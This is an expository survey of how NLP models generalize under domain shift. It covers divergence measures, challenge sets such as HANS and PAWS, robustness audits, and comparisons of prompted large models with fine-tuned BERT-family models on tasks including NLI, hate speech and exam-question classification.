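*Domain Divergences* (2020) tests whether distances between domains predict drops in a pretrained model's performance. It compares 12 distance measures with DistilBERT's performance drops on sentiment analysis, named-entity recognition and part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, verb and so on.

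One of the simplest measures uses only word frequencies. If p(w) and q(w) are the frequencies of word w in the two domains, and m(w) is their average, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

JS = ½ Σ p(w) · log(p(w)/m(w)) + ½ Σ q(w) · log(q(w)/m(w))

This measure is zero when every word is equally frequent in both domains, and it grows as their vocabularies diverge. The proxy A-distance is closer to the theorem because, like the estimate for the Amazon reviews, it depends on how well a classifier can tell the domains apart. The table gives the correlation of three measures with the drop, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship.

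| Measure | Sentiment | Named entities | Parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon divergence of word frequencies | 0.709 | 0.484 | 0.407 |
| Proxy A-distance | 0.538 | 0.426 | 0.477 |
| Cosine distance between text vectors | −0.012 | 0.223 | 0.018 |

No measure was best on every task. Word frequencies did better than the measure derived from the theory on sentiment and named entities, but worse on parts of speech. In a linear fit, a correlation of 0.709 accounts for about half of the variation in the drops, and one of 0.407 for about a sixth. The cosine results also help explain why Yuan and colleagues found vector similarity a poor guide to difficulty when they built BOSS.

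Correlations of this size are compatible with the theorem because it sets an upper limit on the loss, so distant domains may cause a large drop but do not have to. Pretraining may have already taught the model what the unfamiliar words mean, and word counts cannot show whether it has. Chang, Halder and colleagues (2023) also object in *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift* that existing measures generally ignore the specific ways language changes between datasets.

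The equation SD = TD + IDD also shows why Jensen-Shannon divergence alone cannot fully predict the source drop. The divergence measures how different the texts are and is the same from A to B as from B to A. The in-domain difference depends on which domain is harder, so it changes sign when the source and target are swapped. In the invented example, the source drops were 15 in one direction and −8 in the other, but a prediction based only on a symmetric measure would be the same for both.

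### Shared annotators, and the need for target labels

Researchers often create domains by dividing one dataset by topic or genre. Such domains share instructions, annotators and format, so transfer between them involves fewer changes than it would in practice. They may also share spurious cues. If contradictions tend to contain "not" in every genre of an NLI dataset, a model that relies on this cue will transfer well. A model trained on the target genre will have learned the same cue, so the target drop can be near zero even though neither model does the task properly. Challenge sets can reveal that both models rely on the cue.

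In the emotion datasets, the way people collected and labeled the text seems to have mattered more than its language. Piccolo and colleagues found that the best training data for a test set was often the same corpus in another language, such as French Facebook posts for German ones. Training data in the same language as the test set gave tabularisai an average advantage of 4.2 points, though this may not hold for other datasets. It made no difference to XLM-EMO.

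Different datasets do not always represent different domains. By most measures in *Domain Divergences*, many texts were about as close to another dataset as to their own. A small drop in performance between two such datasets may mean only that they overlap.

Measuring the target drop also requires labeled training data from the target domain, and the result depends on how much there is. GoEmotions, where tabularisai had its largest target drop, has 24,802 training texts, while the other nine datasets have between 1,305 and 4,257. Some of that 26.1-point drop may come from the amount of training data rather than the change of domain.

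When target data is scarce, a model can score higher after training on other domains than on the target domain. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) describes a small statistical model that predicts experts' ratings of counseling, partly from the judgments of four language models. Its predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.420 with the experts' ratings when it was trained on the corpus it was tested on, and 0.533 when it was trained on the other two, a target drop of −0.113. The other corpora supplied only 110 to 142 training examples, but the target corpus supplied even fewer. With equal numbers of examples, the correlation was still 0.086 higher for the model trained on the other corpora. The score from training on so little target data is a poor estimate of what is achievable in that domain.

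A developer with enough labeled target text to measure the target drop well may have little reason to use the source model. Ben-David and colleagues used a related bound to calculate that, in settings similar to their Amazon experiment, a developer with more than about 3,130 labeled target reviews is better off ignoring the source reviews, however many there are.

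## Challenge sets and audits of published test splits

A challenge set can reveal that a model relies on a spurious cue, even one that two domains share, because researchers write or select its examples so that the cue gives the wrong answer. Here is an item from HANS, a challenge set for NLI:

- **Premise:** The doctor was paid by the actor.
- **Hypothesis:** The doctor paid the actor.

Every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, but the premise does not entail it. A model that answers "entailment" whenever the words overlap gets this pair wrong. The same model would correctly answer "entailment" for the hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor", so its score on such pairs would not reveal the shortcut.

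### HANS

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which targets three related shortcuts.

| Shortcut | What the model assumes | Premise and hypothesis for which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor." "The doctor paid the actor." |
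| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced." "The actor danced." |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." "The artist slept." |

The researchers expected models to learn these shortcuts because they usually give the right label in MNLI's training data. They counted 2,158 training pairs that support the lexical overlap shortcut and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these with a separate rule about negation and keep the shortcut for everything else.

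McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates for each shortcut, five where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. They chose nouns and verbs that make sense in any combination, so a model cannot reject a hypothesis just because it is implausible. They used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions when an item depends on a verb's grammar. HANS has two labels, so an answer of "contradiction" or "neutral" counts as "not entailed".

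BERT Base, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored about 84% on MNLI. The table shows its accuracy on HANS in percent, averaged over the five templates in each group.

| Shortcut | Entailed hypotheses | Hypotheses that are not entailed |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95 | 16 |
| Subsequence | 99 | 4 |
| Constituent | 100 | 16 |

A program that always answered "entailment" would score 50% on HANS, so systematic errors can look like random guessing in the overall score. BERT was right about half the time when the hypothesis came from a clause after a word like "if" or "unless", but never when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object of the premise.

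BERT probably had the grammatical information needed to recognize a swapped subject and object, since earlier work had found it good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires finding the subject. McCoy and colleagues conclude that MNLI did too little to teach the model to use this information when judging entailment.

They also checked whether people find HANS difficult. Crowdworkers averaged 76% accuracy, well below the 92% that another study reported for MNLI, and three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowdworkers were about equally accurate on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), so the difficulty of the sentences would not explain why nearly all of BERT's errors were in one direction.

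Adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the MNLI training data let BERT do very well on HANS without lowering its MNLI score. To see whether it had only memorized the templates, the researchers withheld some of them from training. BERT's accuracy on the withheld subject-object swaps rose from 0% to 100%. For other templates, the extra training seems to have replaced one shortcut with another. BERT originally recognized every time that a sentence like "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" entails "The banker ran". After training on other HANS templates, it did so only 3% of the time, apparently because it had learned to reject hypotheses taken from subordinate clauses.

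### PAWS and ANLI

Word overlap is also a cue in paraphrase identification, where a model must decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. The usual training set is Quora Question Pairs (QQP), about 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora. Only about 1,000 of these pairs contain the same words in a different order, and 80% of those are paraphrases. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) introduced a dataset in which this cue is much less useful. One of its pairs is "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?"

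The researchers made such pairs by swapping words or phrases of the same type within a real sentence and using a language model to select fluent results. Swaps usually change the meaning, so they also translated sentences into German and back, which tends to preserve the meaning but often changes the word order. Five people judged each pair, and the researchers kept the pairs on which at least four agreed. The full dataset has 108,463 pairs from Quora and Wikipedia.

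BERT fine-tuned on QQP scored over 90% on QQP but only 33% on the Quora part of PAWS. About 31% of the pairs in that part are paraphrases, so BERT did little better than a program that always answers "paraphrase". Adding 12,000 PAWS pairs to its training data raised the score to 85% without reducing accuracy on QQP. The low initial score was therefore mostly due to poor transfer, not to the test being too hard. A bag-of-words model did not learn from the same pairs because it has no information about word order.

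*Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced ANLI, another NLI challenge set. Over three rounds of collection, people found examples that fooled NLI models. HANS and PAWS each isolate a known cue, but a model can fail an ANLI item for many reasons, so a low score on ANLI shows that a model has weaknesses without identifying them.

### How pretrained models learn from rare counterexamples

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) investigated why pretraining sometimes helps on challenge sets. They fine-tuned several models on MNLI or QQP and averaged accuracy over five runs.

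| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS (Quora) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base without pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT Base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT Large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa Base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa Large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

On HANS, the pretrained models did much better than the model without pretraining, and larger models and more pretraining text helped further. On PAWS, pretraining made almost no difference. Every model scored well below the roughly 69% accuracy possible by always answering "not a paraphrase".

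Tu and colleagues suspected that the HANS results arise because pretrained models are better at learning from rare counterexamples in the labeled data. They found evidence against another explanation, that pretraining teaches a model enough about language to handle patterns missing from that data. MNLI does contain some pairs like those in HANS. They counted 727 in which the premise contains all the hypothesis's words but does not entail it. QQP has 247 pairs that use the same words but are not paraphrases.

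To test this, they ranked the non-entailed MNLI pairs by word overlap and removed those with the most. Accuracy on HANS fell as they removed more pairs. After they removed 6.4% of the training data, most pretrained models did no better than models trained from scratch. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not have this effect. That is about 25,000 pairs, so the models must also have learned from pairs with high but incomplete overlap, not only from the 727 closest matches.

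The result fits the analysis by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, in which pretraining helps with features the labeled data leave undetermined but does not correct reliance on a cue the labeled data support. It also means that a pretrained model's HANS score depends heavily on the fine-tuning data. Two datasets of the same size and topic could produce very different scores if one had more counterexamples to the cue.

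The counterexamples in QQP did not help on PAWS, perhaps because a few hundred counterexamples are enough to learn the simpler patterns in HANS but not the harder ones in PAWS. Tu and colleagues trained models directly on nearly 12,000 pairs from each challenge set. All the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but needed all the training pairs to approach 90% on PAWS. HANS uses a small number of templates, and its sentences average 9.2 words, while PAWS sentences average 20.7 words and have more complicated grammar.

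BERT Base stopped improving on MNLI after about three passes through the fine-tuning data but kept improving on HANS until about the tenth. This helps explain why it scored 62.5% on HANS here, compared with 53.8% in earlier work. A developer who stops training when in-distribution accuracy levels off may stop before the model has learned much from the rare examples.

### An audit of 101 train-test splits

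By 2023, many datasets commonly used to test generalization were several years old. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, checked which of them were still difficult. They collected the combinations of training and test data, called splits, from 177 papers published between 2020 and 2022. They kept those whose training dataset appeared in at least four papers, which left 101 splits and 13 training datasets. They then fine-tuned 19 models from the RoBERTa, DeBERTa, OPT, GPT-2 and T5 families, ranging from 60 million to about 13 billion weights.

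For 14 splits, at least one model scored above 90% in-distribution and lost no more than 3 points on the other dataset. Many of these splits are for sentiment analysis, with SST-2 or IMDb as training data and Yelp, Amazon or other film reviews as test data. After training on SST-2, for instance, the largest T5 model scored 95.99% on SST-2 and 97.45% on Yelp. A smaller T5 trained on Yelp itself scored 98.62% there, so the target drop was about one point. Training on MNLI and testing on SNLI also met the standard, as did the lexical overlap part of HANS, which is a challenge set rather than an ordinary change of domain.

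Gupta and colleagues argue that further research on these 14 splits is unlikely to reveal much about robustness. That seems right for comparing new methods, since there is little room for improvement. But the standard requires only that one of 19 models succeed, so a developer using a different model cannot assume that it will succeed too.

No reading comprehension model met the standard. When trained on SQuAD, OPT with 6.7 billion parameters scored 91.79 F1 on SQuAD but 65.63 on Natural Questions, a source drop of about 26 points. When trained on Natural Questions, it scored 80.38 there, so the target drop was about 15 points. Some of the source drop is therefore due to Natural Questions being a harder test, but a substantial part is a failure to transfer.

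For each challenge set, Gupta and colleagues also recorded the best result from any model that scored at least 85 in-distribution. The table shows some of these results and how far each fell below the same model's in-distribution score. Scores are accuracy, except for AddSent, where they are F1.

| Task | Challenge set | Best score | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | C-IMDB, film reviews edited to reverse the opinion | 94.5 | 2.1 |
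| Sentiment analysis | IMDb contrast set, film reviews with small edits | 95.7 | 0.3 |
| NLI | HANS, lexical overlap | 98.9 | −6.8 |
| NLI | HANS, subsequence | 70.3 | 21.9 |
| NLI | HANS, constituent | 71.2 | 21.1 |
| NLI | ANLI, round 1 | 66.0 | 26.1 |
| NLI | ANLI, round 2 | 53.5 | 38.6 |
| NLI | ANLI, round 3 | 49.6 | 42.5 |
| Paraphrase identification | PAWS (Quora) | 50.9 | 42.2 |
| Reading comprehension | AddSent, SQuAD passages with a misleading sentence | 84.1 | 9.7 |
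| Reading comprehension | BoolQ contrast set, yes-or-no questions with small edits | 79.3 | 9.9 |

Models largely solved the sentiment challenge sets, but not most of the sets for the other tasks. The published table gives a best score of 98.9 for HANS as a whole, which must be an error because its three parts are the same size and their best scores average 80.1, so no model can have scored above 80.1 overall. The 98.9 appears to repeat the lexical overlap result.

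The results on HANS also show that a model can stop relying on one shortcut but still use a similar one. A model that no longer treats every rearrangement of the premise's words as entailed may still accept hypotheses copied from a continuous part of the premise.

Better training data may help more than a better model. Gupta and colleagues trained the largest T5 on WANLI, an NLI dataset written jointly by people and AI. It scored 78.3% on WANLI's test data, but 97.8% on the subsequence part of HANS and 79.1% on the constituent part. Both HANS scores are higher than those of any model trained on the older NLI datasets. Scores on ANLI improved less, to 70.1%, 58.9% and 52.7% for the three rounds. Training on WANLI apparently helps models avoid relying on the cues in HANS without making them much better at the broader range of problems in ANLI.

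### CheckList and contrast sets

A challenge set tests one weakness or an unspecified mixture of them. CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2020, instead organizes many small tests by the ability that each requires, such as understanding negation, names or the order of events. It uses three types of test:

- **Minimum functionality tests** contain simple examples that any competent model should get right.
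- **Invariance tests** make a change that should not affect the answer, such as adding a typo.
- **Directional expectation tests** make a change that should affect the answer in a known way.

In the tests for duplicate questions, for example, "Is Elizabeth beating Adam?" and "Is Adam beating Elizabeth?" are not duplicates, although they contain the same words. A question about Hillary Clinton and its paraphrase stop being duplicates if "Diana" replaces "Hillary" in one of them.

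Gupta and colleagues ran 53 such tests on models fine-tuned on QQP. Every model scored above 89% on QQP itself, but average accuracy on CheckList was as low as 51%. Even the best models exceeded 95% on only 24 of the 53 tests. On seven tests, including the one about Elizabeth and Adam, no model exceeded 60%.

Larger models usually did better, but not on every test. On 12 of the 53 tests, accuracy fell by at least 10 points between one size of T5 and the next larger one. Llama 2 and Tülu 2, two newer models with 13 billion weights each, did no better than the largest T5. These figures do not show how often a model would fail in use, because the tests count simple, artificial questions equally, however rarely people ask them.

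Contrast sets, which Gardner and colleagues proposed in 2020, stay closer to real data. An expert makes small changes to an existing test item that usually alter the correct answer. For example, "The plot is slow but never dull" might become "The plot is slow and always dull". The score, called consistency, is the share of sets in which the model gets every version right. A model that relies on a cue common to all the versions will rarely succeed.

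Gupta and colleagues tested Flan-T5, a version of T5 fine-tuned on many tasks with written instructions. They gave the 11-billion-parameter model eight solved examples in its prompt and tested it on eight of these contrast sets, each based on a different dataset, and on CondaQA, a similar dataset about negation. Its consistency was much lower than its score on the original items, even though it had been fine-tuned on the training sets for every dataset except CondaQA. Asking it to explain its reasoning before answering did not improve consistency on any dataset. It was much more consistent than models from 2020 on four datasets, but its consistency was high only on IMDb film reviews.

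Comparing consistency directly with accuracy may make a model look somewhat more dependent on cues than it is, because consistency requires every version in a set to be right. A model that is right on 90% of items, with errors scattered at random, would get all four versions right in only about 66% (0.9⁴) of sets of four. Low consistency still shows that a model does not reliably notice important changes.

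Automatic edits to test items can also change the correct answer. Gupta and colleagues examined five programs that alter words or letters until a model changes its answer. One of them, TextFooler, appeared to fool a large GPT-2 model on 94.9% of the MNLI pairs it had answered correctly. The figure fell to 6% after the researchers excluded edits that changed the correct label and edits that a separate classifier had detected. For most of the programs, around 40% of the edited MNLI pairs no longer had their original label. GPT-4 judged whether the labels had changed, with an estimated error rate of 10% to 20%, so the exact figures are uncertain, but many of the apparent failures were not model errors.

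### Whether success on one test set predicts success on another

Boglioni and colleagues' full results for OPT and OLMo2 show how much a model's robustness can vary between test sets. The researchers removed neutral items, so random guessing would score 50%. The table shows scores for the largest model in each family after training on 128 SNLI examples, averaged over three runs.

| Test data | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
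|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-distribution) | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| RTE, general entailment | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| SciTail, science exam questions | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| WNLI, what a pronoun refers to | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| HANS | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| PAWS | 49.7 | 69.6 |

OLMo2 and OPT have similar scores on SNLI, MNLI and RTE, but OLMo2 leads by 20 points on PAWS, where OPT is no better than guessing, and OPT leads by 16 points on SciTail. A researcher who tested only on the first three datasets would consider the models equally robust.

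Boglioni and colleagues note that for every test set, at least one model generalizes successfully, though "successfully" is generous for HANS, where the best score was 66.7%. More training data would probably help, since OLMo2 32B's score on HANS rose from 52.6% after training on 32 SNLI examples to 60.7% after 64 and 66.7% after 128. Its scores on ANLI and PAWS rose similarly.

These results, published in December 2025, come from openly available models fine-tuned on very little data, so they do not show how well the strongest models of 2026 would perform on HANS, ANLI or PAWS.

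Differences in size and pretraining make it hard to tell from final scores whether robustness on different test sets goes together. Boglioni and colleagues therefore looked at how the scores of a single model changed during fine-tuning. Scores on all the test sets tend to rise as the model gets better at the task, so two sets could appear related for that reason alone. To remove this effect, the researchers used the differences e_d described earlier, which measure how far the score on dataset d is above or below what the in-distribution score predicts. The partial correlation between datasets d₁ and d₂ is the correlation between their differences:

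ρ(d₁, d₂) = corr(e_d₁, e_d₂)

Because the differences average about zero, this is approximately

ρ(d₁, d₂) ≈ Σ e_d₁(t) · e_d₂(t) / √(Σ e_d₁(t)² · Σ e_d₂(t)²)

where t runs over the points in training at which the researchers tested the model. A value near 1 means that the model exceeds its predicted score on both datasets at the same points. A value near −1 means that it exceeds the prediction on one when it falls short on the other.

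Suppose that at four points in training, a model's score on HANS is 3 points above, 1 below, 2 above and 4 below its predicted score. At the same four points, its score on PAWS is 2 points above, exactly as predicted, 1 above and 3 below. The products of the paired differences add up to 6 + 0 + 2 + 12 = 20, and the squared differences add up to 30 for HANS and 14 for PAWS. The partial correlation is 20/√420, or about 0.98.

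The real correlations were positive for some pairs of datasets and negative for others, with no general pattern. They were not consistently stronger in larger models and depended little on whether the models were trained on MNLI or SNLI.

These correlations are hard to interpret when a model scores near chance. OPT 30B scored about 50% on PAWS, so its small rises and falls there may be mostly noise, which would not correlate reliably with scores on other datasets. If a model starts answering "yes" more often, its score could also rise on datasets where "yes" is usually correct and fall where "no" is, even if its understanding hasn't changed. Mosbach and colleagues had also found large fluctuations in OPT's scores during training. But noise is unlikely to explain gaps as large as those between OPT and OLMo2 on PAWS and SciTail, so a result on one test set is weak evidence about another.

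### From challenge sets to ordinary changes of domain

A low score on HANS does not mean that a model will do badly on text from a new source. How much a cue costs there depends on how often it misleads. Let q be the share of test items that contradict the cue, A the model's accuracy on those items and B its accuracy on the rest. Then

accuracy = (1 − q) · B + q · A

If a new domain has a different share q′ but A and B stay the same, accuracy falls by

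(q′ − q) · (B − A)

q′ is very large by design on a challenge set but may be tiny in ordinary text. The 727 pairs that Tu and colleagues counted make up about 0.19% of MNLI. If a model got all such pairs wrong and 85% of the others right, its accuracy would be only about 1.4 points lower than on MNLI in a domain where these pairs were ten times as common, or 1.9% of the total. If they made up 20% of the items, its accuracy would be about 17 points lower.

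This helps explain why BERT did so badly on HANS but lost almost no accuracy when Hendrycks and colleagues moved it from telephone conversations to letters. Both kinds of text came from MNLI, so word overlap probably predicted the label about equally well in each. The calculation may understate the errors this cue causes, since it counts only pairs with complete overlap. A model that relies on overlap may also misjudge pairs in which only most of the words match.

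Tests that select difficult items from ordinary data give a better idea of how much accuracy models lose. MNLI-hard and SNLI-hard consist of regular test pairs that a model labels incorrectly when shown only the hypothesis, so cues in the hypothesis do not help with them. In the audit by Gupta and colleagues, the best models lost about 3 points on MNLI-hard and 7 on SNLI-hard, far less than the losses of more than 20 points on two parts of HANS.

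In some applications, the rare cases matter most. A travel service has to distinguish flights from New York to Florida from flights in the other direction, and a program that checks contracts has to identify which party must pay. Someone trying to deceive a model can also make misleading examples as common as they like. For uses like these, a failure on HANS or PAWS is a good reason to test the model on realistic examples of the same problem before relying on it. A developer who only wants to move a sentiment classifier from film reviews to restaurant reviews would learn much more from a labeled sample of restaurant reviews than from HANS or PAWS.

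## Large prompted models compared with small fine-tuned ones

Suppose a developer has labeled text from one source and needs labels for text from another. They can fine-tune a small model, such as BERT or RoBERTa, on the labeled text, or prompt a large general model with or without a few labeled examples. Brown and colleagues expected prompting to generalize better because a prompted model has less opportunity to learn the peculiarities of one dataset.

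Large prompted models seldom outperform small fine-tuned ones when the new text comes from the same source as the labeled text. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compares fine-tuned models of the BERT family with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard datasets, including IMDb and SST-2. The fine-tuned models matched or exceeded the prompted ones, and they were much faster and cheaper to run. The large models are more likely to outperform the small ones when the new text comes from a different source.

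### Exam questions from five sources

Faraji, Molavi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Bloom Question Classification*, compared GPT-5 with a fine-tuned BERT on classifying exam questions into the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy. The taxonomy sorts questions by the kind of thinking they require, such as remembering ("List the planets") or creating something new ("Design an experiment to test this claim"). The researchers fine-tuned BERT on 80% of one dataset, tested it on the remaining 20% and on four other datasets, and repeated this for all five.

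The table gives F1 averaged over the levels, weighted by the number of questions at each level and multiplied by 100. Each dataset is named after the first author who published it.

| Test dataset | Questions | BERT trained on the same dataset | BERT trained on another dataset | GPT-5, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahya | 600 | 84 | 46–56 | 75 |
| Sangodiah | 415 | 80 | 37–68 | 71 |
| Mohammed | 126 | 76 | 48–69 | 76 |
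| Gani | 1,200 | 91 | 31–76 | 75 |
| Scaria | 1,838 | 84 | 36–68 | 75 |

BERT's average target drop was 28 points. GPT-5 scored higher than BERT on 19 of the 20 shifts between datasets and one point lower on the other. But when BERT was trained on the same dataset it was tested on, it scored higher than zero-shot GPT-5 on four of the five datasets and equaled it on the fifth.

Much of BERT's loss may come from the labels. Faraji and colleagues point out that teachers disagree about which level a question belongs to, so a model trained on one teacher's labels learns a standard that another teacher may not share. The training sets were also small. The BERT model trained on the Mohammed dataset had only about 100 training questions and scored between 31 and 46 on the other datasets.

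GPT-5 did better with solved examples in its prompt. It averaged 81 with the best prompt, which included examples selected by experts and a list of typical verbs for each level. The examples came from the dataset under test, so this result does not measure transfer. The researchers had GPT-5 classify every question in each dataset, which may include the ones in the prompt. With ten examples per level, the overlap would be 60 of the 126 questions in the Mohammed dataset.

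### Hate speech

Results on hate speech are more mixed. In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned each model on one of three datasets: Measuring Hate Speech (MHS), HateXplain or posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. They tested each model on the other two and on two further test sets, ETHOS and HateCheck. They also asked larger models, zero-shot, whether each text was hate speech.

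They measured AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen hateful text as more likely to be hateful than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. AUC does not depend on how strict the model is overall, so a model that calls too many texts hateful can still score well.

The table shows the average AUC on the four datasets not used to train the fine-tuned models. Gemma 3 was not trained on any of them, and its score changes from row to row only because the four test datasets change.

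| Training data | ModernBERT, fine-tuned | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | Gemma 3 27B, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHS | 0.751 | 0.738 | 0.851 | 0.778 |
| HateXplain | 0.680 | 0.709 | 0.788 | 0.796 |
| Stormfront | 0.694 | 0.751 | 0.789 | 0.746 |

On average, Gemma scored clearly higher than the two BERT-style models trained on HateXplain, but only slightly higher than those trained on MHS and about the same as RoBERTa trained on Stormfront. The gaps varied widely between test sets. On HateCheck, Gemma scored much higher than ModernBERT trained on MHS (0.868 vs. 0.714), but on HateXplain it scored much lower (0.605 vs. 0.703).

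Gemma's low score on HateXplain seems to be mostly due to how the prompt posed the task. In another experiment, Girón and colleagues replaced the single question with ten narrower ones, such as whether the text targets a protected group or contains a slur. They then combined the ten answers using a decision tree, a simple classifier that applies a series of yes-or-no tests, which they had trained on one of the other datasets. This raised Gemma's AUC on HateXplain to 0.802. Gemma's weights had not changed, so it must have been able to recognize most of what HateXplain's annotators considered hateful. The single question "Is this hate speech?" worked poorly, perhaps because people and institutions define hate speech so differently.

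The fine-tuned Llama has one billion weights and Gemma has 27 times as many, but Llama did better on unseen datasets after training on MHS or Stormfront and nearly as well after training on HateXplain. This result fits least well with the idea that prompting is more robust than fine-tuning. It also shows that the weak transfer of ModernBERT and RoBERTa cannot be due to fine-tuning alone.

### GPT-3.5 on the BOSS datasets

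In the best-known comparison, from 2023, Yuan and colleagues tested two OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 generation, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo, on BOSS, their suite of difficult distribution shifts. They used three kinds of prompt: an instruction alone, demonstrations from the in-distribution dataset, and demonstrations from the test dataset's own training data. The table shows the better of the two models for each kind of prompt. The fine-tuned model is T5, except on CoNLL, where it is DeBERTa.

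| Test data | Fine-tuned | Zero-shot | In-distribution demonstrations | Demonstrations from the test source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaSent (sentiment) | 47.38 | 74.46 | 77.18 | 79.10 |
| ANLI (NLI) | 36.19 | 48.44 | 50.88 | 49.91 |
| SearchQA (question answering) | 37.47 | 64.38 | 69.55 | not tested |
| WANLI (NLI) | 63.32 | 52.24 | 53.32 | 53.06 |
| CoNLL (named entities) | 69.10 | 51.36 | 57.08 | 56.12 |

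The in-distribution demonstrations give the fairest comparison, because both models learn from the same source. With these demonstrations, text-davinci-003 beat the fine-tuned model on nine of the fifteen out-of-distribution datasets. The fine-tuned model still scored higher on all three named-entity datasets, WANLI, NewsQA and a set of hateful tweets. It also scored higher on the training sources themselves, by 89.40 to 71.21 on MNLI and 93.14 to 82.33 on SQuAD.

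Yuan and colleagues conclude that large models with in-context learning should have priority on out-of-distribution text. Even their own results include six exceptions, so this conclusion is too general. The suite also favors the prompted models because it was selected largely for T5's low scores.

The lead of more than 30 points on SearchQA may have little to do with robustness. Its questions come from a quiz show, and a large model may be able to answer many of them without reading the passage. LLaMA, with 7 billion weights, scored 34 points below T5 on SQuAD zero-shot but 8 points above it on SearchQA. Recalling facts is useful for answering quiz questions, but it is a different ability from finding answers in an unfamiliar kind of document.

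### A smaller drop or a higher score

Prompted models usually have smaller drops than fine-tuned ones but can still score lower on new text. The smaller drops are often reported as better robustness, which can mislead. In named-entity recognition, text-davinci-003 with in-distribution demonstrations scored 48.6 on Few-NERD, the in-distribution dataset, and averaged 48.5 on the three others. DeBERTa fell by 25.7 points, from 79.9 to an average of 54.2, but still scored nearly 6 points higher than text-davinci-003 on the new text.

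Calderon and colleagues made a similar comparison on more ordinary changes of domain. They gave GPT-4 and several other large models four demonstrations from one domain and tested them on that domain and on others. For each task, they compared these models with the fine-tuned model that did best on development data from the source domain. To limit costs, they used three domains and 600 test examples per task.

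| Task | Fine-tuned, in-domain | Fine-tuned, cross-domain | GPT-4, in-domain | GPT-4, cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 95.5 | 91.7 | 95.2 | 94.7 |
| NLI | 91.0 | 89.0 | 87.0 | 86.0 |
| Question answering | 83.7 | 83.5 | 71.0 | 71.1 |
| Aspect-based sentiment | 74.4 | 47.2 | 51.0 | 47.9 |

In sentiment analysis, GPT-4 had a smaller drop than the fine-tuned model and a higher score on new domains. In NLI, GPT-4's drop was also smaller, but the fine-tuned model scored higher on both familiar and new domains. In aspect-based sentiment analysis, the fine-tuned model was far better on familiar domains, but it lost 27.2 points on new ones while GPT-4 lost only 3.1, which left them less than a point apart.

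GPT-4's largest target drops were also smaller than the fine-tuned model's in the two sentiment tasks. In sentiment analysis, the largest drop was 2.0 points for GPT-4 and 10.2 for the fine-tuned model. In aspect-based sentiment, it was 6.9 for GPT-4 and 32.4 for the fine-tuned model. This matters to users who cannot check in advance whether a new domain will cause a large drop.

Like GPT-4, Llama 2 with 70 billion weights did well across domains, scoring 93.9 in sentiment analysis compared with 91.7 for the fine-tuned model. These scores, from a table by Calderon and colleagues, contradict their statement that the fine-tuned models outperformed every large model except the GPT ones.

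One reason the fine-tuned models kept their lead in NLI and question answering may be that all the domains for each task came from a single dataset, MNLI or SQuAD, with the same instructions for annotators. The aspect-based domains and the exam questions each came from several datasets, and the fine-tuned models' performance dropped much more on them. One exception is that the fine-tuned model still did better on CoNLL, even though CoNLL and Few-NERD are separate datasets with different sets of entity types.

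A fine-tuned NLI model can also do fairly well on pairs from another dataset. In *FinNLI* (2025), a BART model trained on general NLI data scored 72.1 on pairs from company reports and earnings calls. The best model fine-tuned for the financial task scored 74.6.

### Demonstrations from another source

A prompted model can also lose accuracy if its demonstrations come from the wrong source. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023) reports a small test of this on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes. The prompt contained 16 demonstrations of each class, labeled "foo" and "bar" instead of "negative" and "positive", so the model had to infer what the labels meant from the demonstrations. The researchers tested four OpenAI models, listed here from smallest to largest, and measured accuracy in percent on 100 reviews.

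| Demonstrations | Test reviews | Ada | Babbage | Curie | Davinci |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 80 | 91 | 94 | 93 |
| SST-2 | Rotten Tomatoes | 54 | 63 | 90 | 93 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | SST-2 | 44 | 61 | 90 | 92 |

The first and last rows use the same test data, so the difference between them is the target drop. It was 36 points for Ada and 30 for Babbage, but only 4 for Curie and 1 for Davinci. With 100 reviews, a difference of 1 to 4 points could easily be due to chance.

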